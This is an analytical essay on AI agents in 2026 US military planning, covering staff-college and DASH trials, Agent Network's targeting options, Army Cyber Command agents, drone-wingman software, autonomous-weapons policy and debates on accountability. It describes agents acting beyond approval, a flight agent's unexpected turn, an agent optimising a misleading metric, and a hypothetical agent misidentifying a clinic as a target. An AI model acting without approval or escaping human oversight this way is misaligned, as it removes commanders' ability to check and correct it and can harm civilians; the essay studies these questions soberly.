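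In its announcement, Scale AI promised agent workflows "always under human oversight". In another article, on what it calls agentic warfare, the company proposed moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and looked forward to agents that run thousands of simulations overnight and to plans that "self-heal" as conditions change. Nobody needs to approve each simulation, because simulations hurt no one, but automatic changes to a plan are more serious. If the commander approved a landing at dawn and the software moves it to noon because a ship is delayed, somebody has to determine whether the approval still holds.

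### The claim of 36 per cent

A more specific claim for agents in planning appeared in October 2026, when Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book. According to the item, independent tests had found that planning teams completed mission analysis (studying the task before drafting courses of action) 36 per cent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. The item attributed the tests to an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

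Without a named tester, the 36 per cent time saving is best treated as a claim by the company that sells the system. It is modest beside the results from the DASH sprints. It would cut a five-hour analysis to about three hours and 12 minutes, which is believable for staff work in which people still read, discuss and agree on the results. A control group suggests that teams with the software competed against teams without it, which would be a better design than a contest between a tool and people. But the item does not give the number of teams, their experience or the method for judging quality, all of which could change what the figure means.

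### What students handed over at a staff college

A trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College gives more detail on which tasks planners can hand over to AI. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by instructor Thad Weist and student Skyler Kepley, describes how 14 students did mission analysis the usual way while two others did it with AI agents.

The two students divided the work among four agents:

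1. One read all the orders and the relevant doctrine, and produced lists of tasks, constraints, shortages and assumptions, together with a running estimate (a regularly updated assessment) for each staff function.
2. A second saw only the base order, its intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine, and wrote about the terrain, the enemy's likely actions and the gaps in what the staff knew.
3. A third combined these results, as a chief of staff might, into a timeline, a mission statement and proposed criteria for comparing courses of action.
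4. The last turned everything into a briefing. It had no access to the original orders.

The human staff took about five hours and the pair took two, half of which they spent setting up the agents. That amounts to roughly 70 person-hours for the staff and four for the pair, although only the staff's figure includes rehearsing the briefing. As in the third DASH sprint, somebody also had to convert documents into a form the agents could search.

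Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent if they left out the slides that relied on graphics. The intelligence section got only 30 per cent, because the agent could describe a map overlay in words but could not draw one. They judged the agents' mission and problem statements clearer than the students'.

Equivalence is an awkward measure here because a score of 100 per cent would have meant an exact match with the human product, so a better mission statement could score lower simply by being different. The trial also used only one staff, one pair and one scenario, and the article does not describe any independent graders. The trial provides reasonable evidence about where the agents struggled, but the percentages deserve little weight. The agents ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, and later models may handle the graphics better.

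Weist and Kepley traced the missing risk assessments to gaps in the agents' instructions. A human staff officer given incomplete instructions might have noticed that a briefing normally covers risk and added it. Doing so would be a small example of the initiative that separates agency from capability. The last agent was especially poorly placed to detect an omission because it received only what the others had passed on.

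The students also delegated more influence than the word "drafting" suggests, because the criteria for comparing courses of action affect which one a staff recommends. If speed gets the most weight, the staff will tend to recommend the fast plan over the one with fewer expected deaths. An agent that proposes the criteria has no authority over the decision, but it can influence the result before any options exist, and a busy staff may not think to question the criteria.

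In a few seminars during academic year 2026, teachers at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in a tabletop wargame (War Room, 2026). Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of each side's moves. Staffs also judge such outcomes in actual planning, when they play a course of action against the enemy's likely reactions, so a model that adjudicated there would influence which plan looks best. In a classroom, students can at least argue about an implausible ruling.

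Some advocates would have agents help through to the end of the planning process. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that agents could draft more thorough courses of action and, once a commander has chosen one, help write the orders, saving hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle. This is a forecast, but the claim about orders fits the staff-college result, because writing orders from an agreed plan mostly involves working with text. An article in War on the Rocks proposes starting with the running estimate and other routine products, and describes developing courses of action as harder because that requires interpretation.

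Software has clearly helped field units with work other than drafting courses of action. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps with using software to improve its fires process, which handles artillery and other strikes. CSET proposes similar tools for resupplying artillery units with ammunition and for the cycle that assigns aircraft to missions. A headquarters repeats both processes regularly, so its staff can compare the software's results with many earlier cases. A staff that asks a language model for a course of action in an unfamiliar crisis has no such record.

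## What authority AI agents hold in 2026

The DASH sprints and the early Thunderforge tests produced plans that nobody had to carry out. In 2026 the US military began putting AI agents into working headquarters, computer networks and aircraft, so it had to decide what they could do without human approval. Official accounts usually describe an agent's tasks, but they are vaguer about when it needs approval and seldom name who is responsible for its mistakes.

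### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. MeriTalk reported that the network is meant to connect staff with agents that analyse operational data, recommend courses of action and speed up coordination that people now do by hand across separate systems. Units would share the network instead of each building its own tools. Its first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means predicting where targets will be or what they will do next.

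The agents can look for options before anyone requests them. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, the system would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options, but it would not select or attack targets on its own. For example, an agent might notice that an enemy air-defence battery has moved and send the staff two ways of attacking it. In the drone-crew experiments, sending information unasked was called "pushing" it, and the synthetic pilot did this poorly.

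Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". That rules out an agent that attacks on its own authority, but it doesn't establish how much an officer must check before approving a target. The network's main attraction is speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) also notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Suppose an option arrives every 30 seconds and an officer needs five minutes to check the intelligence behind one. By the time she finishes the first, ten more have arrived, and she must ignore most of them or approve some unchecked. If she approves a bad one, she or her commander would presumably answer for it, even though the error began in an agent's analysis.

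In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new version of its targeting doctrine that anticipates more independent AI systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and expects future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This resembles the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply any.

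A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, since the passage in the doctrine comes from a chapter on the future. But the statement about a human in the loop covers only the decisions that the Pentagon regards as critical.

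### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command runs, defends and attacks computer networks. In April 2026 it started Task Force Lexington to develop agents for a few jobs, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. MeriTalk (2026) reported that by October it was planning agents for an entire Cyber Protection Team, which defends military networks. The roles include network analysis and analytic support. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described "an agent workforce that works hand in hand with the human workforce".

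The task force considers for each task whether a person should still check an agent's work. It watches how the agents perform, retrains them where necessary, and allows them more independence as they show what they can do. Eubank said these decisions were happening "daily and weekly" inside his headquarters.

Each team of agents checks in daily with a human team, which reviews its work. Eubank also said that all the work currently has a human in the loop. This suggests that, for now, an agent must wait for approval before taking an action such as disconnecting a suspicious computer, and that the daily check is a second look. Part of the task force's job is to decide which tasks agents can do without prior approval, with a person reviewing them afterward. If an agent disconnected a computer at nine in the morning and a person reviewed this at five, a supply depot might already have lost a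 day's work.

A unit gives a new analyst independence in steps. Doing the same with an agent produces evidence about its actual work, which the planning trials of 2025 mostly lacked. Retraining makes that evidence harder to use, because a retrained agent may do worse at something it used to do well, whereas an analyst who learns from a mistake keeps her earlier skills. The command would have to test the agent again on the old tasks as well as the one it got wrong.

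The people who check and retrain the agents would probably have to explain a failure, but Eubank's account does not settle who would be held responsible for it. A separate Pentagon rule on software, which took effect on 8 September 2026, is more explicit. It makes developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI writes or changes for them, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat this code as unverified and record which models and versions they used, and a person must approve any change to functions that are critical for safety or security. The rule does not cover cyber operations, but it shows that an organisation can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong.

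The Army also wants agents that act on what they find. In October it was about to award the first contracts under Project Griffin to two companies, chosen from more than 100 submissions. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the awards were for software that would respond to an intruder either "within prescribed parameters of a human operator" or together with the operator. Under the first arrangement, the operator sets the limits in advance, and might, for example, let the software block any outside address but not shut down a server. During an attack the software would have real authority within those limits, as an air-defence system does after its time limit has passed.

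### Collaborative combat aircraft

An agent that flies an aircraft can kill someone by turning the wrong way, even if the aircraft is unarmed. In June 2026, Anduril and General Atomics won the Air Force's contracts to build the first drone wingmen, Defense One reported. These collaborative combat aircraft share core control software, so in principle an agent could move from one type of aircraft to another.

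One of the programme's test pilots said in War on the Rocks that a single keystroke changed the job from flying to something like handling a dog. In the first live flight with the shared software, the agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and decide for itself which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. An autopilot with fixed rules would have managed this easily, but the agent made an inappropriate turn. The pilot ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. A specialist was on call throughout.

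The agent in that test could choose how to fly within limits people had set, while a pilot watched and could override it. The test pilot expects that agents may one day control the aircraft from engine start to return to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons.

Existing procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. An ordinary drone that loses its link, for example, follows a fixed set of pre-approved actions. An agent, however, may find a good solution that its operator didn't anticipate, which is much of the reason for using one. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, the agent might cut the corner instead of following the boundary, because that lets it cover more ground. An operator who overrides every unexpected action loses this benefit, but some of those actions may cause a collision if nobody intervenes.

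The test pilot therefore proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft with the shared software. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which can differ greatly from how hard they are for a person. A pilot who has flown close air support in the F-16 for 20 years might struggle with the B-2's stealth missions. An agent trained for close air support inside a rectangular area might adapt quite easily to strike missions but have trouble with close air support in an area of another shape.

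The manual would express risk as a probability and take into account how much attention the operator can spare. An invented example shows why both matter. If an agent turns the wrong way once in every 100 turns, and each turn is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrong turn on a patrol with 50 turns is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39

A fighter pilot under fire may miss a mistake that a test pilot with no other task would probably catch, so the same agent could be acceptable on a quiet patrol and too risky in a fight.

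A manual of this kind would depend on probabilities measured in tests, and an enemy will try to create conditions the tests did not include. An operator also could not use it to determine in advance whether a particular surprise was a clever move or a malfunction. It could, however, sort surprises by what they put at risk, so that an operator would allow a shortcut through empty airspace but immediately stop a turn towards another aircraft.

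Responsibility for these aircraft is still unsettled. The test pilot wants guidance on what operators are responsible for as conditions change, and warns that without it they will have no reason to trust the aircraft or take responsibility for its actions. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals, but the pilot reviewed them and concluded that operators still have no guidance on telling a smart agent from a broken one. Tucker (2026) also reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force would need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with agents.

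### Staff member, trained animal, subordinate or peer

A convoy agent that learns that a bridge is down would respond differently in each of these working relationships. As a staff member, it would report the damage, recommend another route and wait for a decision. As a subordinate, it would already know that the commander wants the ammunition delivered by dusk, so it would take the other route and report what it had done. If it worked like a trained animal, it would stop at the bridge and alert its handler, who would have to work out what was wrong. As a peer, it could insist on its own route when the officer disagreed, and somebody senior to both would have to settle the matter.

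Agent Network follows the staff model. Army Cyber Command's agents also fill staff roles, but they gain discretion with experience, as a subordinate would. Collaborative combat aircraft resemble trained animals because the operator has to learn to interpret behaviour that the agent may not explain. The comparison is limited because a handler gets to know one dog, whereas a software update can change how a whole fleet behaves. None of these agents is a peer in authority, since a person can overrule each of them and the agent cannot appeal to anyone.

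### The proposal to command agents

In August 2026 an article in War on the Rocks urged the Pentagon to make a deliberate choice to treat AI agents as subordinates. Its author, who has led military cyber missions, objected to a Pentagon poster that tells staff to "use" AI, because people use tools but command forces. The article proposes that the military put agents under commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that units control, while "humans own the risk".

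The argument starts from mission command and the freedom it gives subordinates. A person who accepts a position becomes answerable for how they fill it, but an agent does not, so the author concludes that the commander must own all the authority and all the risk. An agent would therefore be a subordinate only in the sense that it follows a commander's intent with some freedom in how to do so. It would not be accountable as a lieutenant is, and the British concept note of 2018 made the same distinction.

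Commanders would first have to learn what their agents can do. The author recommends checking results task by task in data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. In all six attempts at one of METR's robotics tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a problem that takes a human expert 30 hours. But it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who knew only the model's average performance would probably trust it with the wrong job. The test pilot rated tasks by their difficulty for the agent for similar reasons.

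The next step is to give the agents an aim, and the author's evidence for this comes from a hobby. The author has run agents at home since 2023 and now has dozens, running on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers. They look for underpriced AI hardware to buy before resellers get it, and they carry on when the author cannot be reached. Guardrails, kill switches and restrictions on their tools limit the damage they can do. This is decent evidence that one experienced person can give agents an aim and leave them to pursue it. But these agents compete only with resellers, and a mistake loses only some money, so it is weak evidence that a brigade could do the same.

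Control of the model matters because an agent that runs on a company's servers depends on its vendor as well as its unit. An enemy can cut the connection, and a contract dispute can stop the model. The author cites the 2026 order for federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action in that dispute after Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic therefore had some say, for a time, over what a military agent could do.

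The government has since moved to end that influence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order of 5 June on AI in national security, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Running models locally would help, but the author admits that the leading open models are Chinese, and the hobby agents run on one of them.

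The memorandum is harder to reconcile with the proposal's last step, building trust by observing how agents perform when cut off from their commanders. The White House requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either without a communications link. An agent that has lost contact can meet the requirement only if someone sets its limits beforehand and it stays within them, so the commander's authority would depend on how well those limits anticipated the situation.

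The author also cites as support the memorandum's phrase that AI systems should "respect the chain of command". On this reading, respecting a rule requires being able to choose whether to follow it, which a subordinate can do and a tool cannot. But the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, so the phrase more naturally means that software must not bypass those people, whether or not it has a place among them.

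Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, to be led by a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon planned to choose its first commander by 7 January and was due to instruct the services on robotics career fields for human personnel by 4 December. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned capabilities with industry, and it does not give AI agents a rank or position.

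### The American rule on human judgment

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is still Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Its 2023 version distinguishes two classes of weapon, as explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. As in 2012, both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version defines this phrase.

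The policy's firmest requirement is that senior officials review an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins and again before the military fields it, unless the weapon is exempt. The deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell how often officials have reviewed weapons or waived the reviews.

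A collaborative combat aircraft that fires only at targets its pilot has selected would count as semi-autonomous. If a software update let it select targets itself, it would become an autonomous weapon and might need both reviews. An agent that only recommends targets fits neither definition, since it doesn't engage anything. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific testing protocols for it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This would bring some planning agents under the directive, which seems justified where the person who approves a strike sees only the information the software selects. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an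 update.

NSPM-11 ordered a revised directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version. It may have an unpublished one, since the targeting doctrine also changed without an announcement, but the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

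The memorandum also covers accountability. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess it as an order that places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators, but its wording is narrower than that. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for "these obligations", which are the ones listed just before it: to protect civil liberties and privacy and to avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The passage does not address a commander who approves an agent's bad plan, though that commander would still be responsible under ordinary military rules.

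### Practice outside the United States

Britain's standard is similar. Its military policy on AI, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British framework refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares these with the American directive and with NATO's principles, which require "clear human responsibility". NATO's phrase concerns who answers for a system rather than how people supervise it, as the British phrases do, so an army could satisfy it by naming a responsible officer who had little practical control. None of these standards specifies what level of oversight or judgment is appropriate, so they all leave room for an agent to act without approval.

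Russia and Ukraine have gone further in combat. Many drones in their war have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. Jamming near the target is less effective because the drone relies less on its link to the operator during that time. If the operator has already selected a particular vehicle, the drone is semi-autonomous by the American definition, much like a missile that locks on after launch. If the drone loses sight of that vehicle and switches to another, it has chosen a target, and the operator may not find out until afterwards.

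Israel provides the largest documented example of software that finds targets. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. At the low end, 200,000 detections would average about 245 a day. Because the figure counts only detections, it does not show how many targets people approved or attacked, or how long they examined each one. Still, it suggests that the hypothetical officer who receives a new option every 30 seconds is plausible.

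There is less evidence about China. The War on the Rocks article on commanding agents claims that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders whom its leader no longer trusts. That would fit Robert Work's 2015 prediction about authoritarian governments. But this is a passing claim in an opinion article, and it does not establish what Chinese agents are allowed to do.

International law has no special rule for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly, but decisions under the convention must be unanimous, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The conference agreed to continue work for two more years. According to Anews'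 *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible text without deciding whether it should be binding. Existing humanitarian law still requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to protect civilians. Public information does not always show how much a human contributed to a particular attack, so outsiders often cannot check a person's part in meeting these duties.

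## Arguments for and against treating AI agents as peers in mission planning

Advocates of treating AI agents as peers in mission planning want more than the American programmes of 2026 offer, since those programmes let people overrule every agent. But few advocates want an agent to sign orders. Most want it to start work without being asked, to criticise plans openly, and to have officers weigh its criticism as they would a colleague's. Their case is for equal agency and, to some extent, equal capability. Opponents mostly argue against equal authority and responsibility, so some of the arguments on the two sides do not conflict.

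### Speed

The argument from speed is that a force that decides and acts first usually gains an advantage, and agents can write and revise options much faster than a staff can. In the third DASH sprint, software took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people. On this argument, officers should let an agent begin and revise plans on its own initiative, because waiting for instructions wastes some of the time it saves.

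Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, accepts much of this in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* and counts the speed and effectiveness of decisions among the most critical capabilities in war. He still wants AI to remain a tool, because a fast process can pursue the wrong measure. During the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's Pentagon judged progress partly by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and even accurate counts would have revealed little about the enemy's determination. Only 2 per cent of American commanders later called the body count an effective measure. If an AI agent revised its plans every minute to improve such a number, it would reach a bad plan sooner.

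Faster drafting also shortens planning by less than the headline figures, unless people stop checking the drafts. Suppose a staff spends 19 minutes drafting and 30 minutes checking, and the commander takes 20 minutes to decide. Software that drafts in one minute cuts the total from 69 minutes to 51, or by about a quarter. To save much more, the headquarters would have to drop the check or the commander's decision. Speed is therefore a good argument for drafting software, but it supports giving AI agents equal authority only if those 50 minutes of human judgement are worth giving up.

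### An agent that can interrupt

One argument for treating AI agents as peers is that they could interrupt when they notice a problem. A tool usually responds only when someone asks it something, and in many disasters nobody knew what to ask. An agent that could interrupt might have stopped two mistaken attacks by American forces. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacker. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, although an American radar aircraft was there to control the airspace.

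In their master's thesis, *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate*, Marine Corps majors Barton and Chuprevich (2022) diagrammed how the causes of each accident reinforced one another, then added an AI teammate to the diagrams. In the Black Hawk case, it would link teams that were not communicating and check the helicopters' identity. On the Vincennes, it would take over tasks as time ran short and regulate how the crew shared information. The diagrams show plausible points at which an AI teammate could have intervened, but Barton and Chuprevich already knew which facts had mattered. A real agent would have had to pick those facts out from many others within minutes.

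Their introduction also contains the best reply to the argument. In October 1960 an early-warning system in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. Both times, people on duty overruled a system that had reported high confidence. An agent that is free to object will sometimes object wrongly, and if it had equal authority, somebody would have to break the tie while missiles might be in flight. But the benefit that Barton and Chuprevich describe comes from the agent speaking up, which doesn't require equal authority.

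### Smaller headquarters

The vehicles and radios of a large headquarters make it easy to find. If software collates reports and keeps the staff's estimates current, the headquarters needs fewer people and less equipment and can disperse and move more often. An article in War on the Rocks makes this case and notes that Army planners are already redesigning command posts after watching the war in Ukraine.

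The main difficulty, which the same article acknowledges, is that spare people help a headquarters survive the loss of a network link, or of a section chief during a crisis. The article therefore proposes cutting mainly the people who produce information, keeping those with the experience to challenge it, and trying the design in one headquarters first. A trial makes sense because the expected benefit is based on reasoning about how headquarters work. It would also need to measure the emissions from any data link to a distant model, since these could make even a staff half the size easy to detect.

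Smaller staffs are a good reason to automate routine work but a weaker reason to treat software as a peer, because better tools can shrink a headquarters just as well.

### Plans that assume an orderly war

Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, make the most ambitious case for treating AI agents as peers. The two officers argue that traditional staff planning breaks a problem into parts and assumes that causes and effects are predictable. For example, planners look for the enemy's "centre of gravity", the part whose loss would make the rest collapse. That centre may move before the staff finishes its plan if the enemy keeps adapting. Liikola and Blomvall want groups of agents to revise plans continuously alongside people, as predictors, critics, advisers "and even leaders".

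Liikola and Blomvall's main example is Crimea. On 27 February 2014 Russian special forces without insignia seized the regional parliament. The operation did not fit the usual categories of war, protest or terrorism, and more than two weeks later Western media were still calling the soldiers gunmen or separatists. Within 19 days Russia had staged a referendum that led to annexation. Liikola and Blomvall think it conceivable that agents would have recognised the risk beforehand, because they are less bound by a planning team's habits, but concede that even broad contingency planning with agents might not have prevented the operation.

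This claim is hard to test fairly. A language model trained today has accounts of Crimea in its training data, so recognising the operation now would not show that it could have done so in January 2014. There is also reason to expect that it would have missed the operation, because these models learn from existing texts, including the doctrine that Liikola and Blomvall criticise.

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes using language models there. The headquarters combines military readiness, alliance management and diplomacy, which answer to different authorities and have different measures of success. Its planners asked several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to define the command's purpose. The models produced a series of tidy frameworks, but each failed somewhere, usually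 because it subordinated one role to another. Denzel warns that a model will fit doctrine neatly onto a problem that doctrine does not suit, and that the staff may never notice.

In this case the planners did notice. Because new frameworks took almost no effort to produce, they could compare many, see where each one failed, and recommend that the commander accept three separate roles. The models helped the staff escape linear planning, but it was people who recognised that the doctrine did not fit. This is one planner's account of one headquarters, but it describes real planning. Liikola and Blomvall would probably accept part of it, because they write that using AI mainly to simplify data could bring back the rigid planning they want to replace.

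### Who answers for a plan

The most common argument against giving AI agents equal authority is that commanders must answer for their decisions and an agent cannot, so command authority cannot pass to it. *Meaningful human command* (2023) makes the argument in legal terms, stating that a military unit, whether human or machine, must be under the command of a legally recognised member of the armed forces.

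The argument has a philosophical counterpart in the responsibility gap, Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for cases in which a learning machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an advanced AI that controls an aircraft and deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, an act for which a person would be tried for a war crime. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has its own reasons for the attack.

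Sparrow considers whether the designers, the commander or the aircraft itself could be to blame. The designers built the aircraft to make its own choices, so they could not have predicted this one. The commander ordered it into action but did not control what it chose. The aircraft made the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow holds that war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such a weapon is unethical. His reasoning depends on the principle that the more autonomous an agent is, the less anyone else is responsible for what it does.

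Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, a planning agent needs an officer to approve its plan before anyone acts on it. Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but expected the pace of battle to create pressure to drop the requirement. The problem can also return while approval is still required. Suppose an agent confuses reports about two neighbouring buildings and recommends bombing what it calls an ammunition store. The commander signs the plan because it looks clear and well supported, and the bombs hit a clinic. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) makes the general point that this debate often treats software that only supports decisions as peripheral, although it can shape what commanders do.

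Several philosophers think that people can close the gap:

- Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among many people. In the clinic case, it could fall partly on the officer who configured the agent, partly on the one who checked the target and partly on the commander.
- Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check". A sufficiently senior person agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does.
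- *The Start Button Problem* (2025) places the blame on whoever starts the system, because that person makes the last human decision without which the harm would not have happened.

All three proposals identify someone to hold responsible, which is useful because people who expect to answer for a plan have a reason to demand better checks. But the blame may still be unfair. The person who pressed the button may have known almost nothing about the risk, and a general who accepts responsibility in advance may have no practical way to reduce it. Dividing responsibility has a different weakness, which *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a military decision that it is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to each. Armies have long dealt with this problem among people, but an AI agent also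 contributes to the decision and cannot take any of the blame.

### The reply from command responsibility

Lawyers have proposed another way to close the gap. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, sets out its three elements:

1. The commander has a superior-subordinate relationship with the person who committed the crime.
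2. The commander knew about the crime, or should have known.
3. The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

If an agent counts as a subordinate, its commander has to supervise it and can be punished for failing to. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, support extending command responsibility in this way. According to Spadaro, they argue that control over an autonomous weapon resembles control over soldiers because a commander can withdraw it, replace it, or limit where and when it operates.

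Spadaro replies that commanders can do all of this with any weapon, yet nobody calls an artillery piece a subordinate. The International Criminal Court looks for "effective control", meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. Signs of this control include the power to promote, discipline and investigate members of a force. Training also assumes that soldiers have common sense and basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter them. A commander can retrain or delete an agent, but deleting it does not punish it.

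The doctrine also requires that someone committed a complete crime, including its mental element, such as an intent to attack civilians. A machine cannot have a guilty mind in law, so even if a court accepted it as a subordinate, it would have committed no crime for which its superior could answer. On the second element, Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that commanders often lack technical expertise, which makes it harder to show that they should have known what a system would do.

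Spadaro's reasoning is persuasive, but it matters less for planning than for autonomous weapons. Command responsibility deals with a commander's failure to act. A commander who signs a plan has acted, and a court can judge that order directly. If she knows a target is a clinic with no military use and orders the attack anyway, it makes no difference whether an agent or a captain proposed it.

Accountability is hard to establish when a commander honestly believes that a clinic is an ammunition store. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) explains that accidents are not war crimes when the people involved had no intent or knowledge. The article replies to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who considers the accountability gap overstated and compares machines' mistakes with people's. His comparison works fairly well for planning. If a captain, rather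 than an AI agent, had confused the two buildings in good faith, quite possibly nobody would have been guilty of a war crime either.

An accountability gap remains below the level of criminal law. Investigators can ask the captain how he made the mistake, and the army can reprimand him, move him to another job or end his career. It can't do any of this to an agent in a way that matters to the agent. Spadaro cites the lawyer James Kraska's broader idea of "command accountability", which includes administrative and other non-judicial measures against commanders. This suits a planning staff better than stretching criminal law. Spadaro also thinks superior responsibility still helps define what commanders must do to prevent war crimes, and commanders still have human subordinates to supervise, including those who set up and check the agent.

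Accountability is a strong argument against giving AI agents equal authority. If officers had to accept an agent's decision, they could reasonably deny responsibility for it, which would widen the existing accountability gap. But this is no reason to stop agents from drafting plans or objecting to them, as long as an accountable person makes the decision.

### Choosing what matters

Denzel's other objection to handing over planning is that somebody with authority has to set priorities, because software cannot find them in the data. Suppose one plan takes a port on Friday with 40 expected casualties, and another takes it on Monday with 10. The faster plan takes the port three days sooner with 30 more expected casualties, or ten for each day gained. Software can calculate that figure, but it cannot determine whether a day is worth ten casualties. A programmer who sets the acceptable number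 in advance is making that decision in place of the commander.

The best reply is that staff officers do not set the commander's priorities either, yet they are full members of the staff. They infer what the commander wants and recommend accordingly, and an agent could do the same. It might even improve the decision by stating how much of one goal to give up for another, which a human staff would have left vague. This reply is fair, and it limits the objection to making the choice, not preparing for it, because accurately predicting what a commander would choose does not give the agent the right to choose.

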